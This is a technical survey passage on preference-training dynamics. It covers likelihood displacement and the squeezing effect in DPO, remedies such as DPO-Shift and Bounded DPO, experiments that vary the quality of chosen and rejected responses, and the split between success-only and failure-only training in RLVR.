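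Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, to training with many examples or long responses, or to the SFT stage. But it also occurred when training used a single prompt and one-token responses, so neither many examples nor long responses are necessary to cause it. It also appeared in models that had not gone through SFT.

In a second experiment with more practical stakes, Razin and colleagues used DPO solely to teach two models to refuse unsafe requests, most of which the models already refused. They sampled two responses to each request and trained the models to prefer refusals over compliance. The refusal rate on the training requests instead fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell similarly on held-out test requests.

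Because the models already tended to refuse, both responses were refusals in more than 70 percent of the pairs, and a separate reward model determined which one was preferred. These pairs resemble the preference for "No" over "Never". Lowering the probability of the rejected refusal made refusals in general less likely and compliance more likely. Refusals also became less likely when the models were trained only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs in which both responses complied.

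Razin and colleagues devised the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score to find such pairs in advance. A hidden embedding is the list of numbers from which the model predicts the next token. The score adds up these embeddings over each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen response's sum. Higher scores predict more displacement. If the chosen sum is (2, 0) and the rejected sum is (3, 1), the score is 6 − 4 = 2. A rejected sum of (0, 2) would give 0 − 4 = −4.

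When models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, chosen from five points along the score's range, the order of the groups by score exactly matched their order by displacement. In the lowest-scoring groups, the chosen responses became more likely, as intended. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict displacement, although earlier work had suggested it as a warning sign. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one, because most embeddings in current models point in broadly the same direction and a longer response adds more of them to the inner product.

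Pairs of similar responses produce weak updates in a reward model, which Xie and colleagues' NormBT corrects by giving those pairs more weight. In DPO, such pairs can be the ones that lower the chosen response's probability the most, so the same correction might make that drop larger.

### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) propose a mechanism that can produce likelihood displacement. This mechanism, the squeezing effect, begins when training pushes down the probability of the rejected response.

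Suppose a model is predicting one token from four candidates with probabilities 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and training pushes down only the last. A gradient step of size 1 lowers that token's logit by 1 minus its probability, or 0.95, and raises each other logit by that token's own probability. The new probabilities are about 0.82, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.01. The rejected token lost 0.04, but the most likely token gained 0.12. The rest came from the two middle tokens, which had received no feedback. If one of them was part of a good answer, the update made that answer less likely.

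Ren and Sutherland prove for a simple classifier that the probability of the rejected option falls and that of the most likely remaining option rises. They add that the effect tends to be stronger when the model already concentrates its probability on a few options, and when the rejected option was unlikely to begin with. In their DPO runs, none of the responses they tracked, which included many variants of the chosen and rejected ones, became more likely. They suggest that the missing probability went to whatever the model already favored, which might explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

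However, squeezing can't explain the single-token results. When the chosen and rejected tokens compete for the same position, the upward push on the chosen token lowers the logits of all remaining tokens by exactly as much as the downward push on the rejected token raises them, so the two effects cancel. This is why the third logit did not change in the first example. Longer responses soon diverge, and the model then predicts their later tokens from different contexts. A downward push on a rejected token then has no matching upward push in the same context. Ren and Sutherland caution that sequences behave in more complicated ways than their theorem describes.

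Unlike in the earlier comparison, the label matters here. The upward push on a chosen token is proportional to 1 minus its probability, so it fades as the model learns, falling to 0.1 when the token's probability is 0.9. The downward push on a rejected token is 0.99 when its probability is 0.01, and it gets slightly stronger as the token gets rarer. Only the factor w, which applies to the whole pair, reduces this push. Measured by the gradient with respect to the logits at each token, DPO therefore has an asymmetry of the learner, which would remain even if the chosen and rejected responses were equally informative.

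In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe the same contrast in terms of curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes. Repeated upward updates shrink the difference between the model's prediction and the target, while repeated downward updates enlarge it, fastest in the directions where the loss is most curved. They first trained a toy three-option classifier toward one option, as SFT would, and then pushed down the probability of a second. The third option's probability also fell, and only the first option's rose.

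They also tracked real models during DPO, GPT-2 on one dataset and the larger Pythia-2.8B on another. A method that counteracts the curvature raised the probability of the chosen responses, slowed the fall in probability of the rejected ones, and stopped the model's most confident response from becoming more likely. This supports their account, although the method could have worked for other reasons. Luo and colleagues treat squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same thing, but the single-token case suggests they differ.

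Two other papers trace the problem to rejected responses that already have very low probability under the model. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, finds that w often fails to suppress the downward push on these "easy negatives" even though their loss is small. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) argues that pushing a very unlikely response down further teaches the model little about the preference while still disturbing other responses. Because many rejected responses remain informative, its method weakens the downward push only when the response is already very improbable. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), likewise attributes squeezing to improperly applied downward updates, but treats downward updates in general as an important part of training.

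If unlikely rejected responses are the problem, building pairs from the policy's own outputs should help, because responses sampled from the policy are fairly likely under it. Ren and Sutherland offer this as a reason DPO tends to work better on a model's own responses than on text from elsewhere. But the refusal experiment used the models' own responses and displacement still occurred, presumably because the two responses in most pairs were so alike.

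### Changing the balance between the two sides

Several methods change the DPO loss so that the chosen response keeps or gains probability. The table compares how hard each method pushes on a response's log-probability, in multiples of βw, the push that ordinary DPO applies to both the chosen and rejected responses.

| Method | Push on the chosen response | Push on the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
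| DPO | 1 | 1 |
| DPO with an SFT term of weight α | 1 + α/(βw) | 1 |
| DPO-Positive with penalty λ | 1 + λ while the chosen response is below its reference probability, otherwise 1 | 1 |
| DPO-Shift with factor f | 1 | f, between 0 and 1 |
| Bounded DPO with mixing weight m | 1 | m at first, approaching 0 as the rejected response becomes less likely |

All four amount to a version of DPO with an extra upward push on the chosen response's probability. They differ mainly in when that push acts.

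**An added SFT term** is always active. It adds the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response, multiplied by α, and leaves the downward push on the rejected response unchanged. With the common settings of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the initial push is 1.05 on the chosen response and 0.05 on the rejected one, so most of the training is SFT. The imbalance grows as w falls, because α stays fixed. Cho and colleagues found that the term pushed the chosen responses in their small training set toward a probability of one, far from the reference model. Plots of the loss suggested that weights of 0.1 or less would change little and that a weight of 10 would be extreme. Training is therefore sensitive to α, and the model may overfit to the recorded answers. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest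 length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusal rates further, but discarded nearly all the data. The filter stopped working once they kept more than about 15 percent.

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in 2024. It subtracts a penalty from the gap between the scores whenever the chosen response falls below its reference probability. Above that level it is identical to DPO, so it does nothing more than DPO to raise the probability further. Cho and colleagues tested it in a toy task with four prompts and four responses each. It stopped the chosen responses from falling but hardly raised one of them, and some responses outside the pairs still gained probability. In their run with a real language model, it raised the chosen responses while staying close to the reference model.

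**DPO-Shift** (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the downward push instead, multiplying the rejected response's score by a factor *f* between 0 and 1. It was motivated by pairs whose responses are identical or nearly so, such as two from UltraFeedback. In one, both responses are the word "Female." In the other, the chosen response says that "Dan, the protagonist" got a coke out of the cooler, and the rejected one leaves out "the protagonist". When the two responses are identical, ordinary DPO does nothing because the upward and downward pushes cancel. With *f* below 1, a net upward push remains, so the pair acts as a weak SFT example.

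Yang and colleagues prove that, after one step, the average log-probability of the chosen responses differs from its value under DPO by (1 − f) times a quantity that depends on how closely the gradients of the two responses align. On UltraFeedback, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, that quantity was positive on average and in 71 percent of pairs. This result is also relevant to the claim in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, which assumes that the gradients are nearly perpendicular. Its check of that assumption used random GPT-2 continuations of "Let's talk about", and real preference pairs may overlap more.

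The drawback is that the gap between the chosen and rejected responses also shrinks in proportion to 1 − *f*. In the one-number model with *f* at 0.5, the step that previously cut "No" from 0.40 to 0.22 leaves it at 0.39. But "No" is then only 4.1 times as likely as "Never", up from 4, whereas the full DPO step made it 6.6 times as likely. This setting therefore prevents nearly all of the learning as well as the fall in the probability of "No". Yang and colleagues recommend values of *f* close to 1 for this reason, and report better results than DPO on a conversation benchmark and in direct comparisons.

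A smaller gap may not do much harm in itself. *Gradient-Gated DPO* points out that a method that protects other responses can end with a smaller gap without making rejected responses any more likely. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites Pollanen (2026), in which a Llama model did worse at logic tasks as the gap grew across values of β, with a correlation of −0.91.

**Bounded DPO**, from Cho and colleagues, weakens the downward push as it takes effect. In the loss it replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture:

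π_mix = m × π(rejected) + (1 − m) × π_ref(rejected)

The reference model's part never changes, so the mixture can't fall below (1 − m) times the reference probability, and lowering the rejected response's probability toward zero eventually does little to reduce the loss. If m = 0.5 and the rejected response starts at a probability of 0.1, the push on it is 0.5 at first, about 0.09 once its probability has fallen to 0.01, and about 0.01 at 0.001. After that, the loss can fall noticeably only if the chosen response becomes more likely.

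Cho and colleagues prove two theorems about this loss for a single preference pair. First, the loss is lowest only when the chosen response has a probability of one and the rejected response has a probability of zero. Ordinary DPO also reaches its lowest loss there, but it can do so with the chosen response at almost any probability. Second, if training starts from the reference model and every step lowers the loss, the probability of the chosen response never falls below (1 − m) times its reference value. This is because a lower loss means that the chosen probability divided by the mixture is at least as large as it was at the start, and the mixture can't fall below (1 − m) times its starting value. With m at 0.5, a chosen response that starts at a probability of 0.4 stays above 0.2.

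These guarantees have limits. Training on many pairs lowers the average loss, but the loss on some pairs can still rise. The ideal solution in the first theorem is a model that gives only one recorded answer, which SFT on that answer would also eventually produce. In practice, developers stop training long before that point, and Bounded DPO stayed close to the reference model in Cho and colleagues' runs.

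They then compared final performance on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The Qwen models had 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

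Bounded DPO scores highest in every column, and with the smaller model it beat DPO at every mixing weight tested. But each figure comes from a single training run, and IFEval has only 541 items, so a 1.9-point lead over DPO is about ten items. The other two remedies don't consistently beat DPO. The SFT term did slightly worse than DPO in mathematics, and DPO-Positive did slightly worse on instruction following with the larger model.

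Another approach keeps the loss the same and changes how training updates the weights. Sharpness-aware minimization computes the gradient at slightly shifted weights, which makes the update respond to curvature. Applying it to the whole network nearly doubles the computation needed for training. Luo and colleagues shift only the final layer's weights, which adds almost no computation, and report consistent gains over DPO with three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

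It is doubtful that such gains hold up more widely. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites Li (2026), who compared 20 variants of DPO and found that none beat the original after correcting for the number of comparisons. This correction can hide small improvements, so the result doesn't show that the variants are useless. Still, there is much stronger evidence that these methods can keep the chosen response from losing probability than that doing so improves the model. In ordinary training, much of the displacement may be harmless because the lost probability goes to responses about as good as the chosen one.

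## Experiments that change only one side of the preference data

Pan and colleagues concluded from an unusually thorough set of DPO experiments that the quality of the chosen responses matters far more than that of the rejected ones. Two other groups reported results that seem to conflict with this. One moved a model's score by 20 points by changing only the rejected responses, and the other improved a model using chosen responses no better than the model's own. All three groups measured final performance.

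### Five tiers of responses

Pan and colleagues started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. They took 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, a public collection of conversations, and 41,633 from UltraFeedback. For each prompt, they gathered five responses from different sources, scored them with a 27-billion-parameter reward model, and used the scores to sort them into five tiers, from best to worst.

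In some runs, they always rejected the worst response and varied the tier of the chosen one. In others, they always chose the best response and varied the tier of the rejected one. Their main benchmark was AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The figures below are win rates averaged over three runs and corrected for the judge's preference for longer answers. The starting model scored 12.7.

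| Tier of the response that varied | UltraFeedback, chosen varied | UltraFeedback, rejected varied | Open Assistant 2, chosen varied | Open Assistant 2, rejected varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 36.5 | – | 20.9 | – |
| High | 30.9 | 33.6 | 17.4 | 19.6 |
| Medium | 26.7 | 34.2 | 17.0 | 19.3 |
| Low | 25.8 | 34.5 | 15.2 | 19.2 |
| Worst | – | 36.5 | – | 20.9 |

On UltraFeedback, better chosen responses added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected responses made a difference of at most 2.9. Unequal spacing between the tiers doesn't explain this, because the rejected responses ranged over 5.3 points of average reward and the chosen ones over only 4.0. Per point of reward, changing the chosen responses had about five times as much effect.

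The asymmetry is much weaker on the other benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, scores varied by 6.1 points across chosen tiers and 3.6 across rejected tiers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the ranges were 3.4 and 2.3. They were nearly equal on IFEval (1.6 and 1.4) and identical on GSM8K (1.8 for both).

Pan and colleagues report no consistent trend as the rejected responses get worse. This is true of Open Assistant 2, but on UltraFeedback the scores on AlpacaEval, MMLU and IFEval all rose each time the rejected responses came from a lower tier. The effect on UltraFeedback is small but probably real.

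### Separating quality from the gap

Raising the quality of the chosen responses also widens the gap between them and the rejected ones, so the wider gap might explain the improvement. To separate the two effects, Pan and colleagues built six more datasets from UltraFeedback. The table lists them in order of the average reward of their chosen responses.

| Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
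|---|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | −6.5 | 3.5 | 33.0 |
| −3.0 | −4.9 | 1.9 | 31.6 |
| −3.6 | −8.1 | 4.5 | 29.2 |
| −3.6 | −4.9 | 1.3 | 28.4 |
| −5.2 | −8.6 | 3.5 | 24.3 |
| −6.6 | −8.1 | 1.5 | 21.3 |

The model's score rises and falls with the quality of the chosen responses. With identical chosen responses, a wider reward gap between chosen and rejected responses added only 1.4 points when the chosen responses had a reward of −3.0, and 0.8 points when they had a reward of −3.6. When the gap stayed at about 3.5 and both responses improved by about two points of reward, the score rose by 8.7 points. That improvement must have come from the chosen responses, because better rejected responses slightly lowered the score when the chosen ones stayed the same. These results favor the view that DPO learns more from the chosen responses, and the same design would help settle the question for reward models.

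These datasets differ in more than average reward. The second row beats the third by 2.4 points, a large gap given that their chosen responses differ by only 0.6 in reward. A model also did all the scoring, and a point of reward between two bad responses may represent a smaller real difference than a point between two good ones. Pan and colleagues defend the reward model by comparing it with a language model judge. The two ranked responses to 10,000 prompts differently, and the reward model's selections produced better policies. This supports using the reward model to select data, but doesn't show that a point represents the same difference in quality across its scale.

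### A formula that treats both sides alike

Pan and colleagues also derived the policy that DPO would reach if it minimized its loss perfectly. For a given prompt, let π_w(y) be the frequency of response *y* among the chosen responses and π_l(y) its frequency among the rejected ones. If the two responses in each pair are independent draws, the best policy is

π_DPO(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × (π_w(y) / π_l(y))^(1/β)

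The formula follows from the odds that one response beats another. Pairs in which response *a* beats response *b* occur in proportion to π_w(a) × π_l(b), and pairs in which *b* beats *a* in proportion to π_w(b) × π_l(a). The loss is lowest when the model predicts these odds exactly, which happens when each response's DPO score equals log(π_w / π_l) plus a constant shared by all responses. Substituting the definition of the score gives the formula.

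Doubling a response's frequency among the chosen responses has the same effect as halving its frequency among the rejected ones, so the formula doesn't imply that the chosen side matters more in general. Pan and colleagues' argument depends on how typical datasets differ. Suppose a prompt has two good responses, A and B, and two bad ones, C and D. Each has a reference probability of 0.25, and β is 1.

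| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency among chosen responses | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Frequency among rejected responses, mostly C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Best policy | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Frequency among rejected responses, mostly D | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Best policy | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Frequency among rejected responses, mostly A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
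| Best policy | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Rejecting D instead of C changes almost nothing, because the chosen responses rarely include either. Rejecting A half the time makes B the most likely response. The quality of the rejected responses should therefore matter little when they are clearly worse than the chosen ones, but a lot when they are about as good.

Pan and colleagues also argue that the chosen responses limit how good the model can become. They point out that if β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the best policy reproduces the chosen responses. But β is usually about 0.1, which raises the ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities to the tenth power. Suppose the reference model, which also supplies the rejected responses, writes a good response 20 percent of the time and a mediocre one otherwise, and the chosen responses are good 30 percent of the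 time. With β at 0.1, the best policy gives the good response 98 percent of the time. In practice training stops well before that point, but the formula allows a model to become much better than the average chosen response.

### When the rejected responses cancel out

One version of online DPO keeps the chosen responses fixed and samples the rejected ones from the current policy. Pan and colleagues prove that this method is close to SFT on the chosen responses.

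While the weight w stays near its starting value of 0.5, the downward pushes average out to zero. Suppose the policy writes reply A with probability 0.8 and reply B with probability 0.2. With a step size of 1, rejecting A lowers A's logit by 0.2, and rejecting B raises it by 0.8. Weighted by how often the policy writes each reply, the average change is 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. The pushes cancel in the same way for any number of responses, because the probabilities add up to one. This leaves the upward push on the chosen responses, plus a weak pull toward the reference model. The approximation gets worse as the scores of the chosen and rejected responses move apart and w moves away from 0.5.

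The cancellation also requires the rejected responses to be a random sample of what the policy writes, which contains no information about which responses are bad. If a judge picks the worst ones, the pushes no longer cancel. The theorem therefore describes an asymmetry in the feedback, since the chosen responses come from a better source and the rejected ones are unselected.

To test the theorem, Pan and colleagues compared this kind of online DPO with SFT on the same chosen responses, which came from the best tier. The table also includes their ordinary DPO run with the worst tier as the rejected responses. All the runs used UltraFeedback.

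| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| SFT on the best responses | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO, best over the model's own | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO, best over worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

SFT and online DPO produced similar models, as the theorem predicts. On AlpacaEval, SFT alone achieved nearly all of ordinary DPO's improvement. But SFT did not improve scores on MMLU and IFEval, while DPO against the worst responses added about 3 points. The contrast with bad responses seems to account for the whole improvement on those two tests. However, the SFT and DPO runs used different learning rates, and on Open Assistant 2 neither method improved IFEval scores.

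### Chosen responses worse than the model's own

*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* offers another reason to worry more about chosen responses than rejected ones. Training that makes a bad response more likely takes probability from all the others, including the good ones, while training that makes one good response less likely still leaves the model many other good ones to give.

The paper tested the effect of data quality on small models from the Pythia family. For high-quality pairs, the model generated 16 responses to a prompt. The best was used as the chosen response and a random one of the other 15 as the rejected response. For low-quality pairs, the model generated only two responses, and the better one was the chosen response. DPO did worse on an even mix of the two kinds than on high-quality pairs alone. Training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning worked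 about equally well with either dataset. This makes sense because a reward model only has to learn which response is better, and the policy then learns from new responses of its own.

The proposed remedy drops a pair when the policy can already write a better response than the chosen one. Before every pass through the data, the policy writes a new response to each prompt, and a reward model scores it against the chosen response. With this filter, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on the mixed pairs did as well as one trained only on high-quality pairs.

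A further test used prompts from HH-RLHF, with a quarter of the responses taken from the original dataset and the rest generated by the starting model. Filtering raised the policy's win rate against the starting model from 54 to 63 percent on helpfulness and from 89 to 94 percent on harmlessness. The filter doesn't use the quality of the rejected responses, so these experiments don't compare the two sides.

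### Choosing the rejected response by rank

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of rejected response had a much larger effect. They sampled hundreds of responses per prompt from the model to be trained and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt, they picked seven responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those nearest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They trained separate models on all 21 possible pairings, using four starting models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

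The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates from a follow-up with Llama 3 8B Instruct and 400 samples per prompt. The starting model scored 23.8.

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest of 400 | Chosen: two deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| Two deviations below the mean | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| One deviation below | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| At the mean | 48.2 | 46.8 |
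| One deviation above | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| Two deviations above | 28.4 | – |

With the highest-scoring response chosen, changing only the rejected response moved the result by 20.7 points, seven times the spread Pan and colleagues found on UltraFeedback. Nearly all of that change came from the ends of the rejected responses' score range. The result changed by less than a point when the rejected response scored between the mean and two standard deviations below it. Khaki and colleagues (2024) also found little difference between rejecting the worst response and rejecting a random one.

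The drop at the upper end fits Pan and colleagues' formula, because it comes from rejecting responses that are almost as good as the chosen ones. Xiao and colleagues also saw the training loss stall in the most extreme case, and they suggest that the model could hardly distinguish the two responses.

The drop at the lower end is harder to explain. These pairs produced the lowest training loss, so the model separated them easily but benefited less. Xiao and colleagues call this overfitting to outliers and argue that the reward gap between the best and worst samples grows with the number of samples until it saturates the DPO loss. But the reward model's scores don't enter that loss, and w starts at 0.5 for every pair. A likelier explanation, though only a guess, is that the worst of 400 responses is often obviously broken, so the model can learn to avoid it without learning about ordinary mistakes.

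Pan and colleagues' tiers probably did not reach either end of the range of response quality. Their best and second-best tiers were 2.3 reward points apart on UltraFeedback, and their worst response was the worst of only five. If scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of five averages about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, well within the range where Xiao and colleagues' results were flat.

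Xiao and colleagues recommend using the worst of five random samples as the rejected response and the best of all the samples as the chosen one. Under this rule, sampling more responses improves only the chosen side. All four models improved as the number of samples grew from 5 to 200, although one dropped slightly at the end. When the researchers instead took both responses from the full set of samples, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 45.2 with 5 samples, 46.9 with 20 and 42.0 with 400. Better chosen responses therefore help once the rejected one is reasonable, even in this study, which stresses the rejected response.

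The source of a response may matter as well as its score. In another experiment, Pan and colleagues took the best of eight responses from the starting model and added it to the existing pair for a tenth of the UltraFeedback prompts. If the new response scored higher than the chosen one, it became the chosen response and the old chosen response became the rejected one. Otherwise, it replaced the rejected response. The AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen responses came from the best tier, a bigger change than any they got by varying the rejected tier, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when the chosen responses were poorer.

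### Learning from two weak responses

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can improve by learning from the difference in quality between two responses, even when neither is better than what the model already writes. In their simplest experiment, they count the bold section headings in each response. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct averaged 5.9 before training.

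| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT made the model's responses more like the examples. DPO taught the model that more headings are better, and it began using far more of them than any response in the data, until nearly every word was a heading. This counts as a large improvement on the experimenters' measure, though no reader would want such a response.

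The effect is smaller with ordinary responses. Geng and colleagues filtered UltraFeedback so that every chosen response came from a model weaker than Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. SFT on these chosen responses lowered the average score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same responses, paired with even weaker ones, raised the score from 63.9 to 64.5.

They then trained Tülu 3 8B SFT, the model that Pan and colleagues had started from. One small model generated all the chosen responses, and a smaller model from the same family generated all the rejected ones, with no judge comparing them. The averages below cover 11 benchmarks.

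| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Tülu's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 preference data | several models, some with over 70B parameters | 63.0 |

The best of the weak datasets matched the original Tülu 3 data, for which GPT-4o had picked the chosen responses from the output of much stronger models. It also matched that data when the starting model was OLMo 2 7B. Even responses from Qwen 1.5B, which is far weaker than Tülu, helped a little. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a smaller model, and its score rose slightly, from 63.9 to 64.3. When they swapped the labels, the score fell from 63.9 to 63.2. The improvement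 therefore came from which responses were labeled as preferred, not from DPO training in general.

Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simple classifier that learns from two teachers. Each classifier has three weights, one per feature, and only the first feature determines the right answer. The student has weights (0.8, 0, 0.6) and is about 80 percent accurate. The better teacher, with weights (0.6, 0.8, 0), is about 70 percent accurate, and the weaker one, with weights (0.3, 0.95, 0), is about 60 percent accurate. Copying the better teacher would make the student worse. DPO-like training instead moves the student along the difference between the teachers, (0.3, −0.15, 0), which mostly cancels their shared mistake of relying on the second feature. Adding this difference once raises the student's accuracy to about 84 percent, and adding it five times raises it to about 87 percent.

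Adding the difference can also hurt the student. If the better teacher had weights (0.6, 0, 0.8), it would share the student's mistake while the weaker teacher would not, and adding the difference once would cut the student's accuracy to about 68 percent. Geng and colleagues prove that such cases are rare when there are many features and the teachers' mistakes are random. For accuracies of 80, 70 and 60 percent and more than 2,000 features, at least nine in ten pairs of teachers would improve the student. The assumption of random mistakes may not hold for real language models, which often learn from overlapping text and may share mistakes.

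*Varying Shades of Wrong* (2024) goes further by training on pairs in which both answers are wrong but the chosen one is less wrong, such as 5 chosen over 40 in the apple problem. According to Geng and colleagues, such pairs can improve performance on tasks like solving knowledge puzzles and writing biographies. Imitating the chosen answers can't explain this improvement, since they are all wrong.

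### Chosen quality relative to the model's own level

These results mostly agree once we account for how the chosen responses compared with what the model could already write. SFT on Pan and colleagues' best tier nearly tripled the model's AlpacaEval score, so those responses were well above its level and it could learn by imitating them. The model could learn little or nothing by imitating Geng and colleagues' chosen responses, so the improvement had to come from the contrast with worse ones.

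Geng and colleagues checked this using seven Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which make 21 pairings. SFT helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than Tülu, and it helped more the stronger that model was. DPO could help at every level of chosen quality, but the benefit leveled off once the chosen responses reached Tülu's level. It also leveled off once the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses exceeded about 0.55 points, as rated by GPT-4o on a five-point scale, much as it did in Pan and colleagues' and Xiao and colleagues' experiments.

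Tülu got worse in two pairings, where the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses and a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. The probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that Tülu learned to avoid good behavior, because even the rejected responses were much better than its own. If so, suppressing good responses is more harmful than *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* suggests.

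The filter in that paper would also discard many of the pairs that Geng and colleagues found useful, but the two papers make different comparisons. The filtering paper found that filtering did better than keeping every pair in datasets that also contained good pairs. Geng and colleagues found that training on weak pairs did better than no preference training. A weak pair can therefore be useful on its own and still be worth dropping when better pairs are available.

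Geng and colleagues found little benefit from making the chosen responses better than the model's own, while Pan and colleagues found a large one. The difference in benchmarks may explain much of this disagreement. Geng and colleagues averaged 11 tests, most of them of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or code, while Pan and colleagues found the largest effect on AlpacaEval and modest effects elsewhere.

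Even on AlpacaEval, though, the quality of the chosen responses doesn't seem to cap the trained model's score. Geng and colleagues raised Tülu's score from 12.2 to 36.1 by training it to prefer Qwen 3B's responses over Qwen 1.5B's, although Qwen 3B itself scores only 17.8. Pan and colleagues reached a similar 36.5 with their best responses, but Geng and colleagues used several times as many prompts, and the test settings may have differed.

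The quality of the chosen responses therefore probably mattered more in Pan and colleagues' results because of an asymmetry in the feedback. Their best responses showed the model something it couldn't yet do, while making an already bad response worse added little information. A direct test would repeat the five-tier experiment with a starting model better than every tier. If the quality of the chosen responses still mattered most, imitating better responses couldn't be the reason.

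## Training on only the successes or only the failures

RLVR experiments can train a model on only correct or only incorrect answers, which the DPO experiments couldn't. Zhu and colleagues found that a model trained only on its incorrect answers could do about as well as one trained on both. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) partly reproduced this result with one of the same models, but two other models got worse or made no progress. Both studies measured final performance, including Pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

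### Splitting the objective by sign

If a correct answer earns +1 and an incorrect one −1, the average reward on a problem is the policy's probability of answering correctly minus its probability of answering incorrectly. Zhu and colleagues split this into two objectives. Success-only training raises the probability of the correct answers the policy samples, and failure-only training lowers the probability of the incorrect ones.

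Every token in an answer gets the same reward. Suppose the policy wrote a token to which it had given probability p. According to Zhu and colleagues' derivation, a reward pushes the logits at that position by amounts proportional to

- for the token it wrote: +p × (1 − p)
- for any other token, with probability q: −p × q

A penalty pushes by the same amounts as a reward, but in the opposite directions. The table shows these pushes for three tokens when the policy writes the first. The last two columns show the results after ten updates with a step size of 1, with the pushes recalculated each time.

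| Token | Probability | Push from a reward | Push from a penalty | Probability after ten rewards | Probability after ten penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | +0.24 | −0.24 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Second | 0.30 | −0.18 | +0.18 | 0.04 | 0.83 |
| Third | 0.10 | −0.06 | +0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Repeated rewards and repeated penalties have different effects, although the first reward and the first penalty are equal and opposite. Both effects eventually shrink, because p × (1 − p) is small when p is close to one or zero. The effect of a reward shrinks only once the first token has almost all the probability. Ten rewards for the first token would cut the second token's probability from 0.30 to 0.04, even if the second token also led to a correct answer. The effect of a penalty shrinks once the wrong token is rare, and the alternatives share the remaining probability.

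Zhu and colleagues see an advantage in how a penalty favors alternatives that were already likely under the model. But the penalty also changes their proportions. The second token starts out three times as likely as the third and ends up nearly nine times as likely. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. In real training, the policy would then produce the second token more often, and if that token were also wrong, training would start to penalize it too.

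### Why the two halves should agree on average

The probabilities of correct and incorrect answers add up to one, so raising one total is the same as lowering the other. Suppose the first token in the example is the only correct answer. Penalizing the second token pushes the three logits by +0.18, −0.21 and +0.03, and penalizing the third pushes them by +0.06, +0.03 and −0.09. These add up to +0.24, −0.18 and −0.06, which is the same push as rewarding the first token.

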